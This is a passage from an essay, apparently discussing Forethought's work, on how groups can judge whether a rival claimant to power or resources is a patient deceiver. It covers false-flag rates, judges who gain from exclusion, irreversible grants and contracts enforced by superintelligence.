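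Refah's coalition gave it a limited share in this sense, and the European judges worried that the party would outgrow it. Dissolution was the opposite extreme, leaving the party with no share and transferring its assets to the Treasury. The judges said such drastic measures were acceptable only in the most serious cases. Requiring broad agreement for constitutional changes might have restrained Refah in office, though a party with two-thirds of the vote could perhaps have met that requirement.

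Some limits can apply to everyone, such as a ban on threats like Alice's, so nobody has to judge who is a deceiver. Forethought is not sure that rivals would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last. Majorities could also misuse general bans by forbidding things that they care little about but that a minority values highly.

### Where the comparison breaks down

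Inspectors can test dust for uranium, but values leave no physical trace to show what a group would do with more power, and the group may not know either. This makes it harder to say in advance what evidence would clear a group of suspicion, because a patient deceiver can copy almost any conduct that judges can reasonably ask of honest groups. *Lying in negotiations* considers finding out what the other party really values, for example by examining its history. Past conduct is useful evidence, but it shows what a group did when it had less power.

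Values can also change. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles. A group may describe its values sincerely today and hold different ones in thirty years, so even a correct clearance can go out of date.

Judges may never learn whether they were right. The Iraq Survey Group could search Iraq after the invasion, but an excluded claimant cannot show how it would have used its share, and an admitted one that behaves well may still be concealing its intentions. The judges in the example could therefore believe that their test wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent claimants when the true figure is 40 percent. The test would then exclude 380 innocent claimants instead of the 95 they expected.

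Without known outcomes, judges also can't check how often innocent groups are secretive, which weakens the advice not to treat secrecy as proof. Secrecy alone still proves nothing, but it will be hard to refute a judge who considers it a strong warning sign. The advice to let claimants correct a lie is weakened even more. If the chance of discovery is only 5 percent, judges have to let a confessing group keep more than 95 percent of its share, and they can't confirm that it has confessed everything.

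When groups judge one another, the judges may have a claim to the same resources as the groups they judge, so each exclusion can leave more for the rest. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, don't receive a share of the uranium they find. This difference weakens the advice to assess aims and capability separately, because a judge who benefits from finding a danger can exaggerate either one.

A judge who gains from excluding a claimant will also find exclusion worthwhile at a lower level of suspicion. Suppose a wrongful exclusion does 10 units of harm and admitting a deceiver does 20. A judge with nothing to gain should exclude a claimant only if the chance of deception is above 33 percent, and a flag from the single test puts it at just 32 percent. If the judge also gains 6 units by taking over the share, the threshold falls to about 13 percent, and the judge will exclude everyone the test flags.

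This temptation may be strongest between groups that resemble each other. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which god, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob each have more to gain from trading with Claudia than with each other. They therefore lose less by shutting each other out than by shutting Claudia out, although Forethought does not draw that conclusion.

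Rawls offers a partial remedy when he asks what principles people would choose if they did not know their own moral convictions, and so could not favour their own side. Real judges can't forget what they believe, but they can agree on the rules before they know which groups will apply, or leave the decision to outsiders if any are available.

Some shares can't be taken back. A group that receives command of an army or settles a distant galaxy may be impossible to dislodge. In such cases judges can't grant a share and revise it later. They can only admit the group or exclude it, and the threshold for admission depends on how the harm of wrongly admitting a group compares with the harm of wrongly excluding it. Exclusion may be irreversible too, if others have divided up everything by the time anyone discovers the mistake.

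Forethought suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could overcome a lack of mutual trust by making "iron-clad contracts" possible. A group claiming a share could then bind itself before receiving it, and the contract would restrict what the group did, whatever its values. This would restore some of the protection that a limited share provides. But the other parties would have to think of every use they wanted to forbid before they signed.

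Without such contracts, judges can still divide a large grant into smaller ones, or postpone it until they know more. Honest claimants go without their share during the delay, and a deceiver may be willing to wait just as long.
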